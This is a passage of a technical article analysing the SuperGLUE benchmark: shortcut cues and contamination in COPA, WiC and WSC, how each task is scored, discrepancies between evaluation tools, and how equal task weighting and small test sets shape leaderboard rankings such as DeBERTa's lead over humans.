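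To remove the cues, five fluent English speakers wrote a second version of each training question, with the same answers but a new opening sentence that made the wrong answer right. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) gives the second version of the shadow question. Its opening sentence is "The garden looked well-groomed", and the correct cause is that somebody cut the grass. Each answer is right in one version and wrong in the other, so its wording alone no longer helps.

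After training on this Balanced COPA, both models did about equally well on easy and hard questions. BERT's overall score fell from 76.5% to 74.5%, and RoBERTa's rose from 87.7% to 89.0%. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that BERT can learn the task to some degree once the cues are gone. But Balanced COPA has twice as many training questions as the original. When they trained the models on a balanced set of the original size, scores on hard questions barely changed, at 72.8% for BERT and 85.4% for RoBERTa. So balancing stopped the models from using the cues, but most of the improvement on hard questions probably came from the extra data.

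SuperGLUE still uses the original questions, and the uneven scores on easy and hard items show that the habits carry over into its test set. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) later found that RoBERTa still averaged 78% on COPA when the words within each answer were in random order. The study attributes this to superficial cues. That seems a little harsh, because a jumbled answer still contains the relevant words, and "rising", "sun" and "shadow" are causally related. But the result does suggest that a system can answer most COPA questions by linking words, without working out what the sentences say.

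### WiC and the missing dictionary

*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced the Word-in-Context task to test whether a system represents a word differently when its meaning changes. The system receives two short contexts that share a noun or verb and answers whether the word has the same sense in both. In SuperGLUE's example, "board" has different senses in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". An example from the original paper in which the sense is the same pairs a context about an expanded window for catching thieves with one about a two-hour window of clear weather.

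WiC's contexts are usage examples from WordNet, a large database of English word senses; VerbNet, which covers verbs; and Wiktionary. If one of these lists two examples under the same sense, the pair is labelled "yes". The test and development sets contain at most three pairs per word, and only 36% of the words in the test set also appear in training, which limits how much a system can gain by memorising particular words.

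Using a dictionary saved a lot of labelling, but dictionaries split words into fine-grained senses. WordNet lists more than 40 for the verb "run", with separate senses for moving fast and for running with the ball. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados therefore removed pairs whose senses were close neighbours in WordNet or fell in the same broad category, such as "shape" or "substance". To check this filter, they had two people judge 100 of the removed pairs. Their average accuracy was 57%, little better than guessing, compared with an average of 80% for people on the remaining pairs.

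Even after this pruning, the task doesn't specify how different two uses must be to count as different senses. Wang and colleagues classify WiC as word sense disambiguation, but in that older task the system chooses a meaning from a list, which shows how fine the distinctions are. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), who include both makers of WiC, argue that the missing list explains much of WiC's difficulty. In their example, "club" refers to a sporting or social club in one sentence and to a body that makes administrative decisions in the other. The human label is "same sense", since both are organised groups, but a language model's answer was "different".

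Zhou and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek families, all older than today's leading systems. The original WiC has been on the web for years and may be in the models' training data, so the researchers built 1,185 new pairs from WordNet. The models averaged 67.7% on these when they answered directly and 71.9% when the prompt also listed the word's possible senses. The gain was larger, from 74.9% to 81.0%, on a second set of 20 words with clearly separate senses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the extra information in the definitions.

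They also had annotators examine 140 of the models' errors on the new WordNet pairs. The annotators first judged each pair themselves, then read the model's reasoning. In 76 cases they decided that the model was right and the official label was wrong or debatable. They found only 19 cases in which the model had misunderstood the word.

These figures are uncertain because a single annotator judged 100 of the cases, and a model's fluent explanation may be persuasive. If the sample is typical, about 15 to 18% of the new pairs have a label that a careful reader could dispute. That is close to the 20% of original WiC pairs on which people and the dictionary disagreed. A system that scores far above 80 on WiC has probably learned how WordNet's editors separate a word's senses, as well as what the words mean.

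### WSC: a repaired version of WNLI

The Winograd Schema Challenge, or WSC, takes its name from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentence pairs.

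Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the design is strong because its sentences come in pairs. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word points to the same noun in both sentences, so it must be wrong in one of them. A program that always picks the nearest noun would get exactly half of the paired sentences right.

In SuperGLUE's version of WSC, the system sees a text with a marked pronoun and a marked noun phrase, and answers whether the pronoun refers to the noun phrase. In the SuperGLUE paper's example, Mark lies to Pete about himself, and Pete puts the lies in a book. The text ends "He should have been more truthful", with "He" and "Pete" marked. The correct answer is no, because "He" refers to Mark, who lied.

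GLUE's WNLI had used the same material as an entailment task. For the example above, the second sentence would be "Pete should have been more truthful", and the answer would be "not entailment".

WNLI also had an accidental flaw that could make a system score far below chance. Suppose the training set paired the story about Mark and Pete with "Mark should have been more truthful" and the label "entailment". The development set might then contain the same story with Pete's name in the second sentence and the opposite label. A system that had memorised which label went with the story would get the development item wrong, and the small training set made memorising easy. Wang and colleagues describe the first text as the repeated part, while the GLUE paper mentions the second sentence, but either repetition would have this effect. Systems made no substantial progress on WNLI, and many teams submitted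 the most common answer for every item.

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues kept the training, development and test sets free of shared sentences. They also returned to the original question of what the pronoun refers to. They chose a yes/no format over a choice among several nouns to test whether a system understands the link between pronoun and noun, without the other strategies that multiple choice might allow.

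The test set still differs in kind from the development set, as the trial version of the SuperGLUE paper acknowledges. The development items are ambiguous sentences in which changing one word changes the answer. The test items come from fiction books and mention more nouns to choose from, but Wang and colleagues call them "more straightforward" and describe their ambiguity as low or absent. Kocijan and colleagues, who treat WNLI and SuperGLUE's WSC as one dataset, likewise note that some items have no twin. The hidden test therefore lacks the main safeguard of the Winograd Schema Challenge, the paired sentences that guarantee a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" will fail half the time.

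The WSC test set is also very small, with 146 items, so each correct answer adds about 0.7 points to the score. The answer is "no" for 95 of them, so BERT's 68.5 in the trial version meant 100 correct answers, only five more than always answering "no" would give. If each pronoun has one correct noun among its candidates, the test covers only about 51 pronouns, one for each "yes" item.

### Shortcuts and copies in the Winograd sentences

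Most research on the weaknesses of Winograd sentences uses the original collection of 273, which supplied much of SuperGLUE's training and development data. The findings therefore apply only indirectly to the hidden test set.

Writing good schemas is difficult. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three an hour. Kocijan and colleagues report that an earlier study found 37 sentences that a system could solve by word association. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs and seldom repair trees, so the rest of the sentence hardly matters.

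Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, searched for such giveaways automatically. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande, a crowdsourced collection of about 44,000 similar problems, scored 89.7% on the 273 sentences. They then deleted both candidate nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had the model choose between the same two nouns. It scored 60.7%, although a person would have to guess. When they kept only the part of the sentence with the pronoun, it scored 64.9%. Some of the sentences therefore contain clues unrelated to the situation they describe, but the model scored much lower with these clues alone than with the full sentences.

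Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when the model answered both sentences of a pair correctly, which lowered its score from 89.7% to 79.4%. That is about what one would expect if the model made its mistakes at random, since 0.897 squared is roughly 0.80. Their more serious evidence came from models without any fine-tuning on Winograd problems. These models had to fill in the word that differs between the paired sentences ("large" or "small") after the correct noun had replaced the pronoun. By the paired measure, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT did no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent common sense came from fine-tuning on tens of thousands of similar problems. That finding concerns models from 2019 and can't be carried over to current ones.

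Another worry is that models may have seen the Winograd sentences in training, because they have been public since about 2011 and articles on AI often quote them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found 132 Winograd schemas in the training data of GPT-3, the model OpenAI released that year. GPT-3 did 2.6% worse on the sentences with no overlap. *GLaM* (2021) reports that the training text of Google's GLaM model overlaps with 157 of the 273 sentences, and with 70 of 104 items in another Winograd set. That set is very probably SuperGLUE's development set, which also has exactly 104 items.

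In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched the models' training text for sentences that had each problem's key phrases close together, not only for exact copies. BERT scored 79.2% on the 53 problems with a match and 69.5% on the other 220. RoBERTa, which had trained on far more text, scored 91.7% on the 252 problems with a match and 85.7% on the other 21. These differences rest on few answers. BERT's advantage on matched problems comes to about five extra correct answers, and RoBERTa's lower score on unmatched problems reflects three mistakes.

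More interestingly, they found that exact copies did not seem to help. For example, the problem sentence "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" appears word for word in the training text, but the copy is just as ambiguous and doesn't reveal who was heavy. Similar sentences are more useful, like one about a box that somebody couldn't lift because it was so heavy. Learning from such sentences is arguably how a system should acquire common sense, so this kind of overlap is a less serious objection to a Winograd score than it appears from the raw counts.

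SuperGLUE's WSC test items were not part of the public collection. They come from fiction, so the books may well be in a language model's training data, but novelists rarely state whom a pronoun refers to.

### How the Winograd challenge fell

The only Winograd contest at a major AI conference took place in 2016. It used 60 pronoun problems, mostly of the kind found in books, and the best of six systems scored 58%. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first result above chance on the main collection of 273 sentences came in 2018, at 57.1%. Scores then rose very quickly. Kocijan and colleagues list 72.5% on the main collection in May 2019, 89.0% on WNLI in June and 90.1% on the main collection in November. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020), Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute much of the increase to the way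 developers reframed the task.

RoBERTa's June result of 89.0% was on WNLI, which Kocijan and colleagues count as having the same test items as WSC. That left much less room for improvement on WSC by the time the final version of SuperGLUE appeared.

Two of Kocijan's co-authors, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped to create the challenge. Its creators had three aims: that people should find it easy and recognise it as common sense, that it should be easy to mark, and that it should be an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. Kocijan and colleagues judge that it met the first two aims and failed the third, as several people had warned. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract "clever tricks" for one narrow kind of ambiguity. Two months later Eduard Hovy, a language-processing researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student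 could probably solve it with the right resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to score far above chance.

They explain that they mistook the human method for the only possible one. People seem to use everyday knowledge to work out what "they" refers to, so the designers assumed that a machine would need the same knowledge and could use it elsewhere. But a system trained on enough text can find the right noun without being able to plan how to pack a suitcase. The collection was also narrow. By their account, only one schema involves reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs, and none involves ethical choices.

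They wrote in 2022, and newer systems have since replaced the language models they criticized for often giving nonsensical answers. But their argument about the test doesn't depend on how good models are. A high score shows that a system can resolve a certain kind of pronoun, but it takes separate evidence to show that this ability goes with common sense in general.

They suspect that no collection of many small questions of a single type can test common sense adequately. They suggest longer tasks instead, such as reading a whole document and answering open questions in free text, but accept that such answers are hard to mark automatically. SuperGLUE required tasks to have automatic metrics, which excluded most tasks of that sort.

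## How each task is scored: accuracy, F1 and exact match

SuperGLUE scores each task by comparing a system's answers with an answer key. BoolQ, COPA, RTE, WiC and WSC use only accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD each use two metrics, which the benchmark averages before computing the overall score.

The table gives the score a system could get on each task by ignoring the question, as measured by Wang and colleagues, because other scores mean little without that baseline. Where a task has two metrics, the scores are in the same order as the metrics.

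| Task | Metrics | Guessing rule | Score of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Accuracy | Always "yes" | 62.3 |
| COPA | Accuracy | The same option every time | 50.0 |
| RTE | Accuracy | The commoner label | 50.4 |
| WiC | Accuracy | The same label every time | 50.0 |
| WSC | Accuracy | Always "no" | 65.1 |
| CB | Accuracy; macro F1 | The commonest of three labels | 48.4; 21.7 |
| MultiRC | F1 over answer options; exact match | Every option true | 61.1; 0.3 |
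| ReCoRD | F1 over words; exact match | The name that overlaps most with the other names | 33.4; 32.5 |

### Accuracy and its floor

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. COPA has 500 test questions, so BERT's score of 69.0% in the trial version of the SuperGLUE paper means it answered 345 correctly. Random guessing would get about 250 right.

Wang and colleagues give little reason for choosing accuracy beyond precedent: COPA's creators recommend it, and WiC's creators used it in their own paper. It suits all five tasks reasonably well, because each item has one right answer out of two. Scores are easiest to interpret on COPA, RTE and WiC, where the two answers are about equally common and random guessing would score about 50%.

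Wang and colleagues set the share of "no" answers in WSC's development set at 65% to match the hidden test set, but the share in the training set is 52%. A system that learns how often to answer "no" from the training set will answer "yes" too often on the test set.

Wang and colleagues also ran a baseline that averages numerical representations of the words in the input and ignores their order. In the trial version it scored 49.6 on COPA, 54.1 on RTE, 54.4 on WiC and 62.2 on WSC, all within five points of guessing. On CB its accuracy was 69.2, about 21 points above guessing. Word choice alone is evidently a useful clue to the label in CB, possibly because certain verbs go with certain labels.

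### CB: why a rare label needs macro F1

CB has macro F1 as a second metric because a system could neglect the few neutral items and lose little accuracy.

F1 is a score for one label at a time. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the system's uses of the label that are right, and recall, the share of the items deserving the label that get it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

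F1 also equals twice the number of hits divided by the sum of the false alarms, the misses and twice the hits. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a label with 20 items counts as much as one with 120.

The guessing baseline for CB always gives the most common label, which covers 121 of the 250 test items, so its accuracy is 48.4%. For that label, its precision is 0.484 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.484 / 1.484, or 0.652. It never gives the other two labels, so their F1 is zero. The average F1 across the three labels is 0.652 / 3, or 0.217, which Wang and colleagues report as 21.7.

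A better system can also score much lower on macro F1 than on accuracy. Suppose that 20 of the 250 items were neutral and the rest were split evenly between the other two labels. A system that got the other 230 items right but divided the 20 neutral items equally between the two wrong labels would have an accuracy of 92.0 and a macro F1 of 63.9.

The drawback of this protection is that a few neutral items have a large effect on the score. With the same made-up numbers, an otherwise perfect system that mistook one neutral item for an entailment would lose 1.0 point of macro F1. If it instead mistook one entailment for a contradiction, it would lose 0.3 points. Either error would lower accuracy by 0.4 points.

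In the trial version, extra training on MNLI raised BERT's accuracy on CB from 84.4 to 88.4, a gain of ten correct answers, and its macro F1 from 80.6 to 82.7. The smaller rise in F1 suggests that most of the additional correct answers were on the common labels.

Class imbalance, the reason for reporting F1 on CB, also affects BoolQ and WSC, which are scored by accuracy. Always answering "yes" on BoolQ gets 62.3 in accuracy but would get 38.4 in macro F1, and always answering "no" on WSC gets 65.1 but would get 39.4. Accuracy is still a defensible choice for these tasks, because their imbalance is milder than the shortage of neutral items in CB and accuracy is easier to explain. But readers have to remember the accuracy baselines when interpreting the scores.

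### MultiRC: options and whole questions

MultiRC has two metrics. F1a is a single F1 score for the label "true" over all 9,693 answer options in the test set. Exact match (EM) is the share of the 1,800 questions on which the system judged every option correctly.

The question about Susan's sick friend has three true options and two false ones. Suppose a system accepts the three true ones and also the false "No". With three hits, one false alarm and no misses, its F1 for this question alone is 6/7, or 0.857. Its exact match score is 0, which seems fair because it has answered both yes and no.

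Exact match drops quickly even when a system makes few errors on individual options. If a system judged each option correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get every option right on only 59% of questions with five options (0.9⁵).

The guessing baseline for MultiRC calls every option true and has an F1a of 0.611. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of options that are true, p, so F1a is 2p / (1 + p). Setting this equal to 0.611 gives p = 0.44, so about 44% of the test options are true. Wang and colleagues label this row of their results "Most Frequent Class", which is wrong for MultiRC because "false" is the more frequent answer.

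SuperGLUE's word-averaging baseline scored 38.8 on F1a in the trial version and 0.0 in the final one. Neither score reflects much understanding. Calling 35% of the options true at random would yield 38.8, and the later score means that the system almost never answered "true". Random guessing can score anywhere from 0 to 61.1 on F1a, depending only on how often the guess is "true".

The same baseline had an exact match of 0.4 in the final version, which is seven or eight questions. Its F1a rounds to zero, so it can have found at most one or two true options in the whole test set, and at least five of those questions must have no true option. According to the dataset's University of Pennsylvania page, every question has one or more correct options, though five exceptions in 1,800 questions don't affect any model's ranking.

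### A metric that changed between drafts

The trial version of May 2019 gives two different pairs of metrics for MultiRC. The task overview table and the paragraph on the overall score list F1a and another metric, F1m, which Wang and colleagues describe as a macro-average F1 over the set of questions. The task description and the results table list F1a and exact match.

BERT's published overall score of 66.6 in that version can be reproduced only if MultiRC contributes 38.9, the mean of an F1a of 68.5 and an exact match of 9.2. The mention of F1m was therefore probably left over from an earlier plan, and the final version uses F1a and exact match throughout.

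Using exact match instead of F1m made the benchmark look harder. If F1m had been used and had come out close to F1a, BERT's average over the six tasks of the trial version would have been about five points higher. The human average would have risen only about half as much, since the human estimates for MultiRC were 81.8 on F1a and 51.9 on exact match.

Exact match is also more volatile than F1a. Between the trial and final versions, BERT's F1a rose from 68.5 to 70.0, while its exact match rose from 9.2 to 24.0. A modest improvement in judging single options can give a model full marks on many questions where it previously got all but one option right.

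### ReCoRD: when two names count as the same

ReCoRD answers are text, so scoring them requires a rule for when two pieces of text count as the same name. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, distributes ReCoRD's official scoring script, which reuses some functions from the script for SQuAD, an older question-answering dataset.

The script first normalizes both the system's answer and the accepted one by converting them to lower case, deleting punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and removing extra spaces. An answer of "The U.S." matches the accepted answer "US" because both become "us".

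Exact match is 1 if the system's answer and the accepted answer are identical after normalization, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Here precision is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the accepted one, and recall is the share of words in the accepted answer that the system produced. The script compares the system's answer with every accepted form and keeps the best result for each metric. It then averages over all questions, counting unanswered ones as zero.

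In the story about the footballer Diego Forlan, a system that answers "Forlan" scores 1 on both F1 and exact match. A system that answers "Diego" scores 0 on exact match because it matches neither accepted answer. Its F1 is 0 against "Forlan" and 0.667 against "Diego Forlan", where its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, and the higher F1 counts.

Normalization fails to match some spellings of the same name. The script deletes hyphens without leaving a space, so "Al-Qaeda" becomes "alqaeda" and shares no words with "al qaeda". It also keeps accents. A system that correctly wrote the Puerto Rican governor's name as "Ricardo Rosselló" would get an F1 of 0.5 and no exact match against "Ricardo Rossello". This problem can affect systems that write out their answers, but not those that pick from the list of names in the passage.

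F1 and exact match give nearly the same scores on ReCoRD, so exact match adds little information. BERT's two scores were less than a point apart, and so were those of the guessing rule. Most wrong names share no words with the right one, so F1 rarely gives partial credit. On MultiRC, however, BERT's F1 and exact match scores were 46 points apart.

F1 on ReCoRD can't fall below exact match, because an answer that matches exactly also has an F1 of 1 and any other answer has an F1 of at least 0. The only exception would be a name that normalization reduces to nothing, such as "The".

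### What other scoring programs report

Researchers who work with the development sets must do their own scoring, often with code from a public library. Hugging Face's *super_glue.py* (2020) follows the official definitions closely. It uses accuracy for the five simple tasks, accuracy and macro F1 for CB, and the official script for ReCoRD.

For MultiRC, the scoring script returns exact match, F1a and a version of F1m. It scores one task at a time and doesn't compute the overall average, so the user has to know which two of the three to combine. Combining the wrong pair gives a much higher MultiRC score, and nothing in the output indicates the mistake.

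The name F1m is used for different calculations. Khashabi and colleagues, who built MultiRC, average precision and recall separately over the questions, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Hugging Face's script computes F1 for the labels "true" and "false" within each question, averages the two scores, and then averages over questions.

Two questions are enough to show how the definitions differ. The first is the one about Susan's friend, where the system accepted all three true options plus the false "No". The second, from the trial version of the SuperGLUE paper, asks whose recovery the Mexican president wished for on Twitter. The answer is the novelist Gabriel García Márquez, and three of the seven options refer to him: his name, his nickname "Gabo", and "The Nobel Prize recipient". Suppose the system accepts only his name.

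- Pooling the options gives four hits, one false alarm and two misses, so F1a is 8/11, or 72.7 on a scale of 100.
- Khashabi and colleagues' F1m uses an average precision of 0.875 and an average recall of 0.667, which gives 75.7.
- Hugging Face's version averages 0.762 for the first question and 0.650 for the second, which gives 70.6.
- Exact match is 0, because both questions contain an error.

Hugging Face's *Metric Card for SuperGLUE* wrongly describes its MultiRC example as returning Pearson and Spearman correlations, which SuperGLUE doesn't use. The example itself is correct, and the description looks like a leftover from the card for GLUE. Hugging Face's library reports scores from 0 to 1, while SuperGLUE's tables multiply them by 100.

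EleutherAI, a research group, maintains another widely used tool, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which runs a model on a benchmark as well as scoring it. On a multiple-choice task, it treats the answer to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's choice. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *scoring and metrics*, such tasks get two scores by default. The first is ordinary accuracy, and the second, "acc_norm", divides the logarithm of each answer's probability by the answer's length in characters before picking the highest.

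Dividing by length can change the answer. In COPA's shadow question, "The sun was rising." has 19 characters and "The grass was cut." has 18. If a model gave them log-probabilities of −12.0 and −11.8, its choice under ordinary accuracy would be the grass, which is wrong. Per character, the log-probabilities are −0.632 and −0.656, so its choice under acc_norm would be the sun, which is correct. If a paper reports only "COPA accuracy", readers can't tell which metric it used.

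Accuracy, the default metric, would be a poor choice for MultiRC. Measured over the separate answer options, it gives 56 to a system that always answers "false" and 44 to one that always answers "true", while F1a reverses the ranking by giving them 0 and 61.1. The F1 function in lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* handles only two labels, so it works for MultiRC's F1a, but CB has three labels and needs its own function. Metric names also vary. Code hosted on Hugging Face reports MultiRC's exact match, the share of questions with every option right, as "acc_all".

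The harness estimates the uncertainty of its scores. For an average such as accuracy, it uses the standard formula. For F1, it resamples the items at random many times and measures how much the score varies. On MultiRC this probably makes F1a look more certain than it is, because the harness resamples the items one by one even though options from the same question or paragraph tend to be right or wrong together.

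### One model, two scores

According to the harness's notes on SuperGLUE, its developers scored the base size of Google's T5 v1.1 on the development sets with both the harness and T5x, Google's software for T5 models. The model averaged 71.35 with the harness and 69.47 with T5x.

| Task and metric | T5x | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, accuracy | 78.47 | 79.36 |
| CB, macro F1 | 83.93 | 83.63 |
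| CB, accuracy | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| COPA, accuracy | 50 | 63 |
| MultiRC, F1a | 73.81 | 73.45 |
| MultiRC, exact match | 33.26 | 33.26 |
| ReCoRD, F1 | 71.34 | 68.86 |
| ReCoRD, exact match | 70.09 | 69.85 |
| RTE, accuracy | 78.7 | 78.34 |
| WiC, accuracy | 63.64 | 65.83 |
| WSC, accuracy | 75 | 75.96 |

COPA accounts for 1.6 of the 1.9 points between the two averages. Its development set has 100 questions, so those 1.6 points come from 13 answers. Both programs count correct answers, so the scoring formula can't be the reason. The programs must have run the model differently, perhaps in how they worded the input or read off the answer, but the notes don't show how.

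On ReCoRD, the harness reports an F1 about one point below its exact match, which is practically impossible under the official definitions. Either the harness defines F1 differently or its code has a bug. This probably changes the overall average by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, but anyone who compared the two ReCoRD F1 scores would think the model had lost 2.5 points when its exact match had barely changed.

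On CB, both accuracies are 49 of 56 items, but the macro F1 scores differ by 0.3. The same formula could easily produce that difference if the model's seven errors were on different items each time.

Accuracy and F1 on CB also get mixed up in print. *Overview of the SustaiNLP 2020 Shared Task* (Wang and Wolf, 2020), which reports on a competition to run SuperGLUE with less energy, lists CB scores of 82.2 and 87.6 for a small BERT model, and the caption gives the order as accuracy, then F1. The caption must have the order backwards, because 219 correct answers out of 250 make exactly 87.6%, while no whole number of correct answers makes 82.2%. Alex Wang is also the first author of the SuperGLUE paper, which may have caused the confusion by putting accuracy first in its trial version and F1 first in its final one. The average of the two scores is the same either way, but a reader who trusted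 the caption would put the model's accuracy 5.4 points too low.

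## How the eight task scores become one number

SuperGLUE's overall score is the average of its eight task scores, so each task counts for 12.5% of the total. CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD have two metrics each, which Wang and colleagues average first to get the task score. The only reason they give for equal weights is that they had no fair criterion for weighting some tasks more than others.

GLUE also averaged its task scores, and the method is still common. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), a mathematical study of leaderboards, calls the arithmetic mean the default for suites such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. It also repeats two standard complaints, that a few unusual task scores can have too much influence on the mean and that a point gained on one task may not be comparable to a point gained on another. SuperGLUE's best-known result has both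 problems.

### People and DeBERTa, task by task

When Microsoft announced that DeBERTa had outscored people, a single model averaged 89.9 and an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, averaged 90.3, compared with 89.8 for people. The table uses the scores that the paper *DeBERTa* (2020) took from the leaderboard on 6 January 2021, with paired metrics already averaged.

| Task | People | DeBERTa ensemble | DeBERTa minus people |
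|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CB | 97.35 | 96.65 | −0.7 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
| MultiRC | 66.85 | 75.95 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Sum | 718.3 | 722.3 | +4.0 |
| Mean | 89.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 |

DeBERTa scored higher than people on BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD, the three tasks that ask questions about a passage, and lower on the other five. Its 9.1-point lead on MultiRC is more than twice its 4.0-point lead summed over all eight tasks. Without MultiRC, people would be ahead, averaging 93.1 to DeBERTa's 92.3, but dropping any other single task would leave DeBERTa ahead. The human score on MultiRC, by far the lowest of the eight human scores, comes from the dataset's makers, not the SuperGLUE team's own annotators.

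The AI Index (2021), an annual report on AI, noted that DeBERTa's higher average score than humans did not mean that AI systems had surpassed people on every task. DeBERTa had in fact surpassed them on fewer than half.

The margin also depends on design decisions unrelated to this comparison. On MultiRC, DeBERTa led by 6.4 points on F1a and by 11.8 on exact match. If F1a had been the only MultiRC metric, its overall lead would have been about 0.2 points. If Wang and colleagues had averaged all eleven metrics directly, the lead would have been 1.4 points, because MultiRC would have counted twice. Averaging within tasks first is the better choice, since otherwise a task would gain weight by having more metrics.

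DeBERTa also scored higher than people on BoolQ and ReCoRD, the two tasks that the team added after the trial version. Over the original six tasks, people average 89.63 and DeBERTa averages 89.60.

The single model's lead was even smaller. Its task scores add up to 719.0, against 718.3 for people, so its mean is 0.09 points higher, which is almost exactly how much one correct answer on WSC adds to the mean.

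### What equal weights do

One answer on WSC, which has 146 test items, changes the overall score by 0.086 points, while one answer on ReCoRD, which has 10,000, changes it by about 0.001. A WSC item therefore counts as much as about 68 ReCoRD items.

Weighting tasks by size would give ReCoRD too much influence. If every test item counted equally, ReCoRD would make up 49% of the score, and DeBERTa's lead over people would grow from 0.5 points to 2.1. If the weights followed the number of training examples, ReCoRD would make up about 80%, and SuperGLUE would mostly test the ability to fill in missing names in news stories. Equal weights are easier to defend than either alternative, but they make the total depend heavily on a few small test sets.

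Dehghani and colleagues note that a plain average implicitly gives more weight to tasks with more room for improvement. This happened on SuperGLUE between 2019 and 2021. The best baseline in the SuperGLUE paper averaged 71.5, and the DeBERTa ensemble averaged 18.8 points more. WSC, MultiRC, COPA and ReCoRD accounted for 72% of that rise. WiC accounted for 5%, because systems had little room to improve on a task where people score only 80.

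People would move ahead in the human comparison if MultiRC's weight fell from 12.5% to below 7.4% and the other seven tasks shared the rest equally. That is a fairly modest change, and there is no principled reason to prefer either weight.

Leaving out a task is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Dehghani and colleagues, who measured how often the winner changes across four-task subsets, also compared the full SuperGLUE ranking of their 55 models with the ranking on each task. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 when every pair is reversed. The average over the eight tasks was 0.648, which means that a single-task ranking put roughly 82% of pairs in the same order as the full ranking, on average.

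The winners varied more than that figure suggests. Among a smaller group of model designs, the Switch Transformer came first on the full benchmark, the Universal Transformer on WSC alone, and a mixture-of-experts model on WiC alone. But the results at the bottom were stable, and three designs never reached the top five in any task combination the study lists. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that such suites are good at screening out designs that do poorly on most tasks. A SuperGLUE average is therefore more reliable for separating strong systems from weak ones than for choosing between two strong ones.

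### How much of a top score is chance

Any test set is a sample from a larger pool of possible questions, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. This variation is usually measured by the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a system that answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly. For DeBERTa on WSC, that is √(0.959 × 0.041/146), or 1.6 points.

The next table applies the formula to the DeBERTa ensemble's eight task scores. It treats each score as the share of correct answers, which is only approximately true of CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD. It also uses the corrected figure of 3,000 test items for RTE.

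| Task | Test items | Effect of one item on the overall score | Standard error of the task score | Share of the overall variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3,245 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 4% |
| CB | 250 | 0.050 | 1.1 | 18% |
| COPA | 500 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 4% |
| MultiRC | 1,800 | 0.007 | 1.0 | 14% |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1% |
| RTE | 3,000 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 3% |
| WiC | 1,400 | 0.009 | 1.1 | 18% |
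| WSC | 146 | 0.086 | 1.6 | 38% |

To get the standard error of the overall score, one squares the eight tasks' standard errors, adds them, takes the square root and divides by eight. The result is about 0.33 points. CB and WSC together have 2% of the test items but account for more than half of the variance.

The true figure is probably higher, because MultiRC questions share paragraphs and a few neutral items can noticeably change CB's macro F1. The calculation also leaves out random variation in training, since fine-tuning the same model twice gives slightly different systems.

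DeBERTa's 0.5-point lead over people is thus about one and a half standard errors even if the human estimate is treated as exact, and that estimate is less precise than the model's score. The gaps between the leading systems were smaller. *ERNIE 3.0* (2021), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu on its model of the same name, lists the top scores on 3 July 2021 as 90.6 for ERNIE 3.0, 90.4 for Google's T5 + Meena and 90.3 for DeBERTa.

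Two systems that answer the same questions tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the difference between their scores varies less than it would if they had answered separate samples. How much it varies depends on how many items only one of them gets right. If two systems at DeBERTa's level shared half their errors, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.35 points, and if they shared 90%, it would be about 0.16. The gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 among those three leaders are too small to show which system was better.

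A few more correct answers could change a model's rank. In January 2021, T5 + Meena had an overall score of 90.2, just behind DeBERTa. By July it had gained three more correct answers on COPA, one more on WSC and a few tenths of a point on RTE and BoolQ. The four extra answers account for about three quarters of the rise in its overall score and, on the published figures, would have been enough to overtake DeBERTa.

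*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* provides a general formula for this situation. Suppose a system trails the leader by Δ points on the mean of *m* tasks, and its developer can raise individual task scores by training specially for them. List the possible gains from largest to smallest as G₁, G₂ and so on. The developer then needs the smallest number of tasks *k* for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + G*ₖ* ≥ *m* × Δ

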